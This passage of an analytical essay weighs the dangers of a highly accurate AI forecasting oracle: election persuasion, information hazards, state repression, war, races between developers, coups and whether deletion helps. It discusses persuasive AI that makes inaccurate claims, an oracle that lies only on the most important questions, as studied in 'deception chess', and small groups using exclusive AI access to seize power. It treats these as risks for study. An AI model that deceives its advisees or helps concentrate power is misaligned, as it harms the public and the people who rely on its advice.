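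Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it less than half a point more persuasive. Filling the conversation with checkable claims helped much more. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect also lowered the accuracy of the models that gained most from it. An honest oracle would not prevent this, because it could accurately predict that a false claim would persuade someone.

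Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders had mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the variation to context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then reported a much harder test. Its 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

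These results weaken a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, although giving away a few pence is a very mild case of this. The AI's advantage also came from speed and volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

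Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, and the effect faded that much before polling day, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. If the conversations took place on the eve of the vote, they might move it by 0.6 points. Even one voter in 20 is optimistic, because the participants were paid and typically spent 14 minutes talking.

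Campaigns already search for the most persuasive message, mostly by experiment. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on their advertisements in 2018 and 2020. It found that persuasive advertisements were hard to identify in advance. Testing helped, but mainly for campaigns that could afford to show the winning advertisement widely. The testing company Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

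An oracle would make this search cheaper and easier to hide. At $8 a forecast, a campaign could compare 1,000 advertisements for $8,000 without showing any of them to a voter. Alexander predicts that political consultants will use AI forecasters this way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations are already using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

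### When true answers do harm

An oracle's answers can also hurt people even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists many kinds of hazard but does not judge how common or serious they are, or whether they outweigh the benefits of knowledge.

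One kind arises when only one side of a deal has the information. In Bostrom's example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer low prices, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. An investment firm with an oracle could have a similar effect on a financial market. If other traders knew that the firm sold shares only when it had forecast a fall, they would be foolish to buy from it. As more traders learned this, the firm's advantage would shrink, but the market would shrink too because some useful trades would stop.

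AI forecasting companies say they have made money on prediction markets and shares, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's bot recently beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on finance. But none of these companies appears able to predict well enough to make others afraid to trade.

Giving everyone the same information can be harmful too. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of developing an illness that costs £200,000 to treat. If they each pay £2,000 into a fund, it will on average cover everyone's treatment. But if an oracle first publishes the names of the ten who will become ill, the other 990 have no reason to pay, and each of the ten faces the full £200,000. Bostrom calls this an unveiling hazard. He adds that rich people might stop supporting a welfare system if they knew that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it.

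Restricting access to trustworthy users would help with the used-car problem only if those users didn't trade on what they learned. In the insurance example, the harm comes from publishing the answers to everyone, but that example requires far better predictions about individuals than any current system can make.

### Surveillance and repression

Governments already act on predictions about individuals. The law professor Daniel Solove writes in an essay for TeachPrivacy, his training company, that courts widely use software to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that his score came from statistics about other people. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge because the judge had the final say over the sentence.

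In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police in Xinjiang, China, used with a system for flagging people as suspicious. Using too much electricity was one of the signs that could lead to an investigation. Much of the system seemed to apply simple rules to a huge amount of data, so it was far less capable than a superhuman forecaster would be.

A repressive government needs much less accuracy than a fair court does. If 100 people in a city of 100,000 will organise protests next year, a forecaster might flag 80 of them, along with 5 per cent of everyone else. The police would then have a list of 5,075 names, of which fewer than 2 per cent would be correct. The list would be useless to a fair court, but a ruler willing to detain innocent people could lock up everyone on it and remove four-fifths of the organisers. The weak results on predicting individuals are therefore less reassuring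 about repression than about other uses.

Acting on the list also makes it impossible to check whether the list was right. Solove and his fellow legal scholar Hideyuki Matsumi call this the preemptive intervention problem. Once the police have detained someone, nobody can find out whether that person would have organised a protest. Companies can create a similar problem by bringing about what they predict. In the podcast conversation *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes an applicant whom a hiring algorithm rates as unemployable. If most employers use similar software, nobody hires the applicant, and the rating appears correct.

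Even a well-meaning government could leave a dangerous system to its successors, and checking the character of the present owners doesn't address this risk. Bostrom imagines a "twenty-first century Stalin" who takes over a country and has the security service go through citizens' old emails and web searches, from a time when his enemies had no reason to be careful. A future ruler could do the same with a more capable oracle and the records it had used.

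The larger fear is that a state could identify likely dissidents years before they did anything. Officials already act on predictions about individuals from risk scores and crude flagging systems, but that doesn't show that anyone can predict dissent well years in advance.

### Diplomacy and war

A government could use prediction plus search on a rival state. It might list 500 possible moves in a border dispute, ask the AI how the rival would respond to each, and choose the one predicted to gain the most territory without starting a war. The rival's leaders would be in the same position as the voters in the advertising example, but the AI would have far fewer past cases to learn from, and much of the relevant evidence is secret. The value of *r* for such questions is unknown. Governments also have good reason to hide any military use of AI forecasts, so a lack of public examples would be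 weak evidence that it is rare.

Knowing more can put a state in a weaker position. Bostrom gives the example of a state that threatens to start a limited conflict which might get out of control. The threat can work because neither side is sure how the crisis would end. Suppose the rival learns that the state has an oracle which forecasts how the state's leaders will behave in a crisis. The rival can reason that those leaders would hardly risk a crisis they knew would end in nuclear war, so the threat must be a bluff. The state is then less able to deter an attack, even if nobody outside its government ever sees the oracle's answers.

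The same knowledge could also prevent wars. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational governments may fight because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and that a war would do damage worth 10 to each side. State A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 60 in a settlement. State B puts A's chance at 40 per cent and won't concede more than 50, so no deal is possible. If both believed an oracle's estimate that A's chance was 55 per cent, A would accept anything above 45 and B would concede anything up to 65.

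But B has to believe the forecast. If A owns the only oracle, B will suspect A of publishing only the answers that suit A. An oracle that neither side controlled would be more likely to keep the peace, although it is hard to see why A would share its military secrets with such an oracle.

### The first owner

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that whoever controlled the first oracle would gain "immense power". They also worried about the race to build it. If two equally skilled teams could each build an oracle in two years, and one spent another six months checking that it was safe, the other team would finish first. Teams would be more tempted to skip the checks if the prize for finishing first were bigger.

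Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman later turned this into a mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which each team chooses how much caution to sacrifice for speed. More teams or greater hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's progress. A reasonably good oracle could supply that kind of information to teams racing to build a better one.

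Racing also makes it less safe to assume that the oracle is honest. The methods for building an honest predictor are untested and restrict what developers may do in training, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to skip them. A large reward for the first owner therefore makes both misuse and misalignment more likely.

The size of the reward depends on how long the lead lasts, and at the moment it looks short. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put general-purpose models about 9 to 12 months behind the best specialised forecasters. Bostrom argues that if a country cannot keep its weapons secrets for more than about one generation of technology, inventing new generations faster doesn't increase its lead, and both sides simply reach the more destructive weapons sooner. A government that believed this about oracles, and was confident that no rival was about to overtake it, would have a selfish reason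 to slow down.

### Exclusive access as a route to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Anyone seizing power has traditionally needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. One of the main risks the paper describes is that a few people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, get exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Other people might not know what those systems could do.

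This argument applies only partly to an oracle, which cannot replace soldiers because it doesn't act, but could help plotters decide when to move and whom to trust. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If an oracle helped the plotters choose officers who each had only a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, that probability would rise to 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. Published tests give no reason to think that today's systems could screen officers that well, but the example shows how a modest improvement in judging individuals could greatly weaken one of the main protections against a coup.

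This argument counts against the form of withholding Wilson wanted, in which a small group of careful researchers would use an oracle in secret. Secrecy would keep the oracle away from terrorists, but it is also the arrangement that would most help a group that wanted to seize power, because outsiders would not know what to guard against. Locking the system away from everyone, including its owners, would avoid this problem for as long as it stayed locked.

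### Do rivals cancel the advantage?

If both candidates in an election use equally good forecasters to choose from equally varied advertisements, each gains 3.2 points and the effects roughly cancel. An owner with a better forecaster gains only the difference, which is 1.9 points if each side has 1,000 options and the owner's forecaster has an *r* of 0.5 against the rival's 0.2. Competition has a similar effect in markets, which is why Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat his profits.

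This reply works best when the two sides are evenly matched and nothing irreversible happens before the weaker one catches up. A nine-month lead is long enough to win an election or carry out a coup, even if it may be trivial in most industries. Many of the people an oracle might be used against, such as protesters, are not rivals and have no forecasters of their own to counter the state's.

Equal access also leaves power with whoever supplies the system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. Both campaigns might rent the same oracle, but its owner could still refuse to answer certain questions from one of them or see what each was planning.

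### Can the targets adapt?

People change their behaviour when they know that someone is trying to predict it. An army can choose its patrol routes at random so that no oracle can predict them. Voters could learn to distrust chatbots. Forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe, so an owner who used an oracle's advice often enough would make its record of past behaviour out of date.

Voters' defences against AI persuasion look weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that it had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

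People also can't adapt to something they don't know about. A voter sees the one advertisement a campaign chose, not the 999 it rejected. Acting at random has drawbacks too, and ordinary people can't choose their friends or opinions by tossing a coin. The reply is strongest for armies and trading firms, which expect opponents to study them and can afford countermeasures.

### Do the same forecasts help defenders?

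An oracle that plotters can use to find out which officers would join them can also show a government that a coup is likely. A regulator could use one to find weak banks before a speculator does. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. A persuasive AI that gives people many accurate facts may also leave them better informed.

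Defenders benefit only if they have access, so this reply supports letting more people use the system rather than destroying it or reserving it for a few. But attackers and defenders don't always need the same amount of help. An attacker can search 1,000 plans for the one that works, while a defender may have to prepare for most of them. The defender has the easier job when one measure, such as requiring banks to hold more capital, protects against many attacks.

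The defenders' own questions create a further risk. A health ministry might reasonably ask the oracle which kinds of attack on the water supply would do the most damage, so that it could protect against them. The resulting list would also show an attacker where to look, saving most of the work of searching. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it can arise even if every item on the list is already public. The ministry would therefore have to guard the oracle's answers as carefully as the oracle itself.

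## What is its advice worth, and can people use it well?

Defenders can benefit from an oracle only if its answers lead them to better decisions. One argument for using an oracle is that officials now often rely on very vague forecasts. Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a June 2026 conference at which Tetlock said that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. A prominent expert has little to gain from giving a number and may lose status if it proves wrong. An AI forecaster will give a number for almost any question, and its users can check its record.

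### From a forecast to a decision

A government considering a policy wants to know what difference it would make. Economists often find out with a randomised trial, which gives a programme to some people chosen at random and compares them with the rest. But trials take time, and officials usually have to decide without one.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether AI could predict the results of such studies, nearly all of them randomised, from the plans researchers registered in advance. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 studies.

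Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between outcomes such as test scores and incomes. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Astra's median error was 0.053. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other studies. Some of that error comes from chance variation in the trials. On the results where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145.

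Suppose an education ministry is considering tutoring for 100,000 pupils at £200 each. It values a gain of one standard deviation in a pupil's test scores at £2,500, so the programme is worth its cost if it raises scores by at least 0.08 standard deviations. An AI forecasts a gain of 0.10 standard deviations. The expected net benefit is £2,500 × 0.10 − £200 = £50 per pupil, or £5 million in all.

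The forecast could easily be wrong, however. A mean squared error of 0.0145 corresponds to an error of about 0.12 standard deviations, or £300 per pupil. If errors follow a bell curve, there is a 43 per cent chance that the programme would cost more than it is worth. Knowing the true effect in advance would let the ministry cancel the programme in those cases. The value of knowing it is

£300 × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))], with *z* = 50 ÷ 300,

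where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area to the left of *z*. This comes to about £96 per pupil, or £9.6 million. A trial would not reveal the effect exactly, but a good one costing £1 million would probably be worth running first. If the AI had forecast a gain of 0.30 instead, the same calculation would give only about £400,000, and the ministry should start the programme without a trial.

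A real ministry should use the uncertainty for its own programme instead of this average, because a few studies accounted for much of the error. Vivalt asked each model for a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the range contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider. The models could therefore identify, to some extent, the programmes that most needed a trial.

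These results are much more encouraging than the older ones on conditional questions, or the large errors that small models made about climate interventions. They also concern cause and effect, since choosing people by lot removes background conditions like the one that made the opposition appear to cause recessions. But Vivalt could match only about a tenth of the original questions to a suitable published result, and favoured studies with detailed plans, so an AI might do worse on a minister's one-page proposal. Nobody runs randomised trials of wars or coups either, so success with tutoring programmes is weak evidence of how well AI can predict a rival government's response to a threat.

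### Wars, epidemics and AI safety

A forecast can be useful even when nobody can change the event. Suppose an aid agency can store food in any of 100 regions for £2 million each. If fighting breaks out in a region where it has stored none, flying food in costs £20 million. Storing food is worthwhile wherever the risk of fighting is above 10 per cent.

An agency that knows only that the average risk is 5 per cent will store nothing and expect to spend £100 million on five emergencies. An AI might identify ten regions with a 32 per cent risk and 90 with a 2 per cent risk. The agency would then spend £20 million on storage in those ten regions and expect to spend £36 million on emergencies in the other 90, saving £44 million.

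About seven of the ten warnings would be false alarms, although storing the food would be the right decision each time. Officials who expect the public to blame them for false alarms may ignore good forecasts. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke alongside Tetlock, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. If 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000, she counts that as a success.

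Alur and colleagues note that armed forces already use forecasting to assess threats and predict conflicts. Destroying an oracle would not end that practice, but it might make the forecasts less accurate.

In an epidemic, an early warning can matter more than a precise one. If infections double every four days, a city that acts eight days sooner has a quarter as many infected people when it acts. An AI that reads local reports in many languages every day might provide that early warning.

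Conditional forecasts could then help officials choose a response. One of Alexander's examples is forecasting how a COVID vaccine mandate would affect deaths from COVID and from myocarditis, a heart inflammation that is a rare side effect of some COVID vaccines. A government needs both figures because the first alone would make a mandate look better than it is.

Alexander thinks AI safety could be one of the first fields to act on AI forecasts because many people who work on it already take forecasting seriously. Forecasts could quickly influence their grants and policy proposals, although politicians are hard to persuade. The main obstacle is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. A funder might do better with narrower questions, such as which of 50 proposed experiments would reduce a particular kind of failure. Funders could also follow Vivalt's suggestion for economics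 and spend research money where the AI is most uncertain and the answer could change a decision.

### Do people forecast better with an AI's help?

An accurate forecast is of little use if people misread or ignore it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could make good use of an AI assistant. In November 2023, 991 participants answered six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean the next month. One group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. The control group had an older model, instructed not to give forecasts.

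People with the good assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad assistant made errors 28 per cent smaller, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out an unusual question about Bitcoin, errors were 41 per cent smaller with the good assistant and 29 per cent smaller with the bad one.

Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent. People who used it still did about as well on that question as the control group, so most of them probably didn't copy its answer. Perhaps discussing a question with a capable model helps even when its numbers are poor. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment cannot show why the assistants helped.

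The AI in that experiment was a weak forecaster by current standards. When the AI is much better than the people it advises, they can lose accuracy by not following it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, describes a pilot study with 77 people in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some teams had access to a language model. Ming then sorted the people in those teams by how they had used it:

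| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The people who used the AI to check their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything, which would have scored 25. According to Ming, they used the model to support what they already thought. Even those who mostly adopted its answers did worse than the weakest of the four models did alone, which scored 7.1. The 42 people with an AI averaged about 13.5, only slightly better than the people without one.

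The groups of nine are tiny, and Ming did not assign people to different ways of using the AI. The nine who did best were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so how they used the AI may not explain their accuracy. But the overall result is a reason not to assume that a person using an accurate AI will be at least as accurate as the AI.

Over-reliance was a smaller problem in this pilot than poor use of the AI. Anyone who had copied its forecasts exactly would have beaten most of the other participants. But copying is dangerous when users can't detect the AI's errors, or when everyone copies the same one. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their assistants worsened the group's combined forecast by making individual forecasts too similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) likewise found no sign that language models' typical errors had spread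 to forecasters on Metaculus. But those forecasters are experienced and care about their scores, and the study did not assign AI help at random. Its result may not apply to busy officials who have only minutes to decide.

### Combining forecasts by formula

People can also use a formula to combine their forecasts with an AI's. Even an AI that forecasts less accurately than they do can improve the result, provided that its forecasts tend to differ from theirs in the direction of the correct answer.

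Suppose a market gives every event in a set a 70 per cent chance. Half of the events have a true chance of 60 per cent, and the AI forecasts 40. The other half have a true chance of 80 per cent, and the AI forecasts 100. The AI is always off by 20 points and the market by only 10, but moving the market price a third of the way towards the AI's forecast gives the correct probability in both cases.

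*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found a modest version of this effect on 4,974 questions, using four models that anyone can download. The best model's Brier score was about 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, groups of forecasters or statistical methods. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35 per cent. The models changed the forecast more where fewer people had taken part. Showing a model the existing forecast beforehand roughly halved the value it added. An official who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask the AI before telling it what the department thinks.

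No single arrangement of people and AI is best for every subject. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets in which people, AI traders or both bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. People alone did best in some fields and mixed markets in others.

### Who already decides with AI forecasts?

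Outside trading, few institutions seem to base their decisions on AI forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) describes a survey of people who help organisations plan for the future. Between 60 and 69 per cent used AI to gather and summarise material, but few used it throughout the planning process. Most of the benefits described above are therefore still predictions.

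Kayyem wants AI to inform officials up to the point of decision, with "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts. That rule is sensible for deciding who is accountable, but it improves the decision only if the official can tell when the AI is wrong. In Ming's pilot, the people who checked their guesses against an AI did worst.

### Advice from a player who may want you to lose

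An official who consults a much better forecaster may be unable to check its reasoning or tell whether it is honest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed studying this problem in chess, where machines are already far better than people. A player receives advice from an oracle chosen at random, which is either friendly and advises the player in order to help them win, or hostile and does so to make them lose. The player knows the chance of getting each kind but not which one is advising.

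Suppose the player has a 50 per cent chance of winning alone, a 99 per cent chance if they always follow a friendly oracle, and no chance if they always follow a hostile one. Always following the oracle is better than ignoring it only if the oracle has more than about a 51 per cent chance of being friendly. Miller and colleagues assume a chance low enough that blind trust would be a mistake, then ask whether the player can still benefit by choosing which advice to follow.

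They most want to find how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before a player should listen to it. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice, and can then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests. This shows whether the advice has any influence.

A hostile oracle has to give good advice until it can suggest a move that looks strong but fails several turns later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended only terrible moves. A friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand, because the best move may look absurd to a human and a hostile oracle could give the same reasons for a bad one. Similarly, a government that follows only the advice it understands may lose much of the benefit of a superhuman adviser.

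Desperate players are easier to exploit. If a player's own chance of winning has fallen to 5 per cent, following the oracle's advice blindly makes sense even when the oracle is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues would exclude such positions from the experiment because they reveal little about how to judge advice. But a government facing defeat in a war could be in a similar situation, and might follow an oracle it had good reason to distrust.

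### The games people played

Miller and colleagues wanted to train AI systems for all the roles. In November 2023 volunteers tried a simpler version with human advisers, which the organiser described in *Deception Chess*. A weak player called Alex played against a computer while three stronger players advised him. Alex knew that two of them were trying to make him lose, but not which two.

Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. The liar also invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a move the honest adviser had recommended. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later, the honest adviser suggested a quick way to win by giving up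 material, but everyone found it too suspicious to follow.

Alex mostly judged the moves, not the advisers. He said it was much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and that he played better than he would have alone. This somewhat supports using advice from a source that may be dishonest. But the advisers were only moderately stronger than Alex, while an oracle might be far more capable than anyone who consulted it.

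In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost. The honest adviser called one capture a horrible blunder, but time was running out and the player made it on a liar's advice. Afterwards he said he was sure this adviser had been lying. The organiser thought the larger skill gap had helped the liars, because the advisers could not explain their moves in detail and had to appeal to general principles, which can support bad moves as well as good ones. The player was also confused about chess notation and had misunderstood how many liars there were.

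The organiser ran only these two games, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that identifying the liar and making a good decision are different skills. The winner misjudged his advisers, while the loser correctly suspected one of his.

Users could also check an oracle's record over hundreds of past forecasts. But a good record would not rule out the possibility that the oracle gives false answers only to the most important questions, much as Alex's patient liar had planned to do.

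### Is forecasting worth doing for its own sake?

Harford objects that people who rely on even an honest and accurate AI would miss the thinking involved in working out an answer. He compares this to having a language model write an essay, which may be excellent but spares the person the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. Similarly, scenario planning (in which a group works through several possible futures) is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think together about events they don't expect.

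Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He suggests that good forecasting requires an open mind. If so, officials in a government that left all its forecasting to machines might become more dogmatic, even if the forecasts improved.

A scenario-planning practitioner made a similar argument in a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation. The practitioner doubted that people often read the resulting reports, and thought the main benefit came from bringing the right people together. Automating the work could weaken leaders' ability to imagine different futures and narrow the options they consider.

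This is a good reason for officials to keep forecasting, but a weak reason to destroy or withhold an AI that forecasts better than they do. A department can ask its staff to write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. It can also train them with forecasting tournaments while using the AI for urgent decisions. Most of the thousands of forecasts an AI could make in a week wouldn't replace any human discussion, because nobody would have had time to make them.

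Chess gives some reason to hope that people can use such advice well. Machines have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet professionals still play and use the machines to prepare. Miller and colleagues mention signs that top players have picked up ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. But this may not carry over to an official with a deadline, who may only want the answer, because people play chess for its own sake.

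Ming's pilot shows how hard it may be to keep people thinking. A separate group of 30 people used a model that refused to give answers and instead asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Thirty per cent of them worked through questions with the AI, compared with 21 per cent in the main study, and they remained accurate. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI did no better than people without one. Users disliked the model, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

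Harford concludes only that people should think hard before handing forecasting over to machines entirely, which is compatible with using AI for most forecasts.

### Are predictions exercises of power?

Véliz makes a more political objection. She tells Green that predictions in public life are usually "power plays in disguise". A technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell AI, though the announcement sounds like a description of the future. If people believe the prediction and act on it, it comes true. She advises people to treat predictions as invitations to defy them. She also notes that Roman law restricted predictions of a person's death because people so often made them come true by murder.

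Her argument is strongest against confident claims from people who benefit if others believe them. It applies less well to an AI that gives probabilities, has a public record and loses accuracy when it exaggerates. Conditional forecasts can even help people follow her advice, because they show which actions would lead to a different future. But even if the AI has a good record, whoever controls it still decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

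Véliz also says that nobody knows the future and that companies should prepare for events instead of trying to predict them. Nobody knows it for certain, but superforecasters and the best AI systems do much better than chance. Preparation also depends on prediction, as the aid agency's choice of regions shows. Her advice suits rare disasters better, because forecasters have few past cases of them to learn from.

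She accepts predictions about whole populations, for example in public health and supply chains, but argues that nobody should make them about individuals. In her view, refusing someone a job or a grant because of a forecast punishes them for something they haven't done. The poor results on predicting individuals support her conclusion for a different reason, since many of these refusals would be based on wrong forecasts.

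Her hiring example shows why shared software makes this worse. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software, the chance is 20 per cent. More accurate software would reduce that figure, but all ten employers would still reject the people it misjudged.

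A complete ban on predictions about individuals would also prevent helpful ones. A doctor who predicts that a patient will probably have a heart attack can offer treatment, which the patient can refuse. This differs from the hiring case mainly in the harm a wrong prediction does, since the patient may take unnecessary pills while the applicant loses a job.

Telling people what an AI expects them to do could also change what they do. A student who learns that she will probably drop out might give up, or work harder to prove the AI wrong. The forecasting experiments described above don't show which is more likely, because their participants predicted public events rather than their own choices. A university could find out by telling a randomly chosen group of students their forecasts and comparing their dropout rate with that of students who weren't told.

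## Would destroying or withholding it remove the danger?

Destroying an oracle would mean losing its possible benefits, from better-targeted disaster relief to safer AI research. That loss might be acceptable if the danger disappeared too. Whether the danger would disappear depends mostly on who else could build the same system, and how soon.

### The case for deletion

A deleted system cannot answer anyone's questions. Thieves cannot copy it, a new government cannot use it against its opponents, and its owners cannot quietly start using it again if they are losing a war.

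Locking a system away is less secure than destroying it, because somebody has to keep it locked. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a spy steals it, an employee leaks it or new owners switch it on, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent.

Deletion could also give researchers and legislators more time, even if a replacement was certain to come. Nobody has measured the two quantities on which the safety guarantee for Scientist AI depends, and legislators would need to decide what a state may do with accurate forecasts about its citizens.

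Publicly deleting the oracle might also calm rivals who were building their own mainly because they feared this one, but only if they believed it was really gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. So even if inspectors watch a company wipe its servers, they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

The owners would have to delete more than the parameters, because they could rebuild the system from its training code and data for the price of another training run. Other developers could train a new model to imitate its stored answers, and some of those answers would be dangerous in themselves, such as a health ministry's list of the worst possible attacks on the water supply. The researchers would also remember how they had built the system.

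### Ten groups that could build it

Suppose ten groups could each build the oracle, and each independently refrains with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

To bring that down to 5 per cent, each group would have to refrain with a probability of about 99.5 per cent.

If one of the ten groups has already built the system and destroys it, there is still a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine builds another. The chance may be higher, because the rivals now know that it can be done. If knowing this lowers each rival's chance of refraining to 80 per cent, the chance of a replacement rises to 87 per cent. The group could avoid encouraging its rivals by destroying the system in secret, but then it could not reassure them that the system was gone.

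The groups' decisions are unlikely to be independent. A rumour that one group has started building could prompt all the others to start. But suppose all ten sign a treaty that has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and nobody builds the system while it holds. The chance that anyone builds it is then at most 10 per cent, even though each group is no more likely to refrain than before. A ban with compliance that everyone can verify could therefore achieve much more than ten separate promises.

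### How long would the delay last?

Nobody can measure how quickly rivals would rebuild an oracle that doesn't exist yet. The closest evidence is how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the best models that companies keep on their own servers.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison of cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models could complete.

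| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |

Raschka's figures are for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it.

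None of these comparisons measures forecasting. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models trail specialised forecasters by about six months. Adding the three to seven months in the table suggests that in roughly 9 to 13 months, anyone will be able to download a model that forecasts as well as today's best specialised system. Developers could shorten this by putting an open model inside the kind of research program that the specialised systems use.

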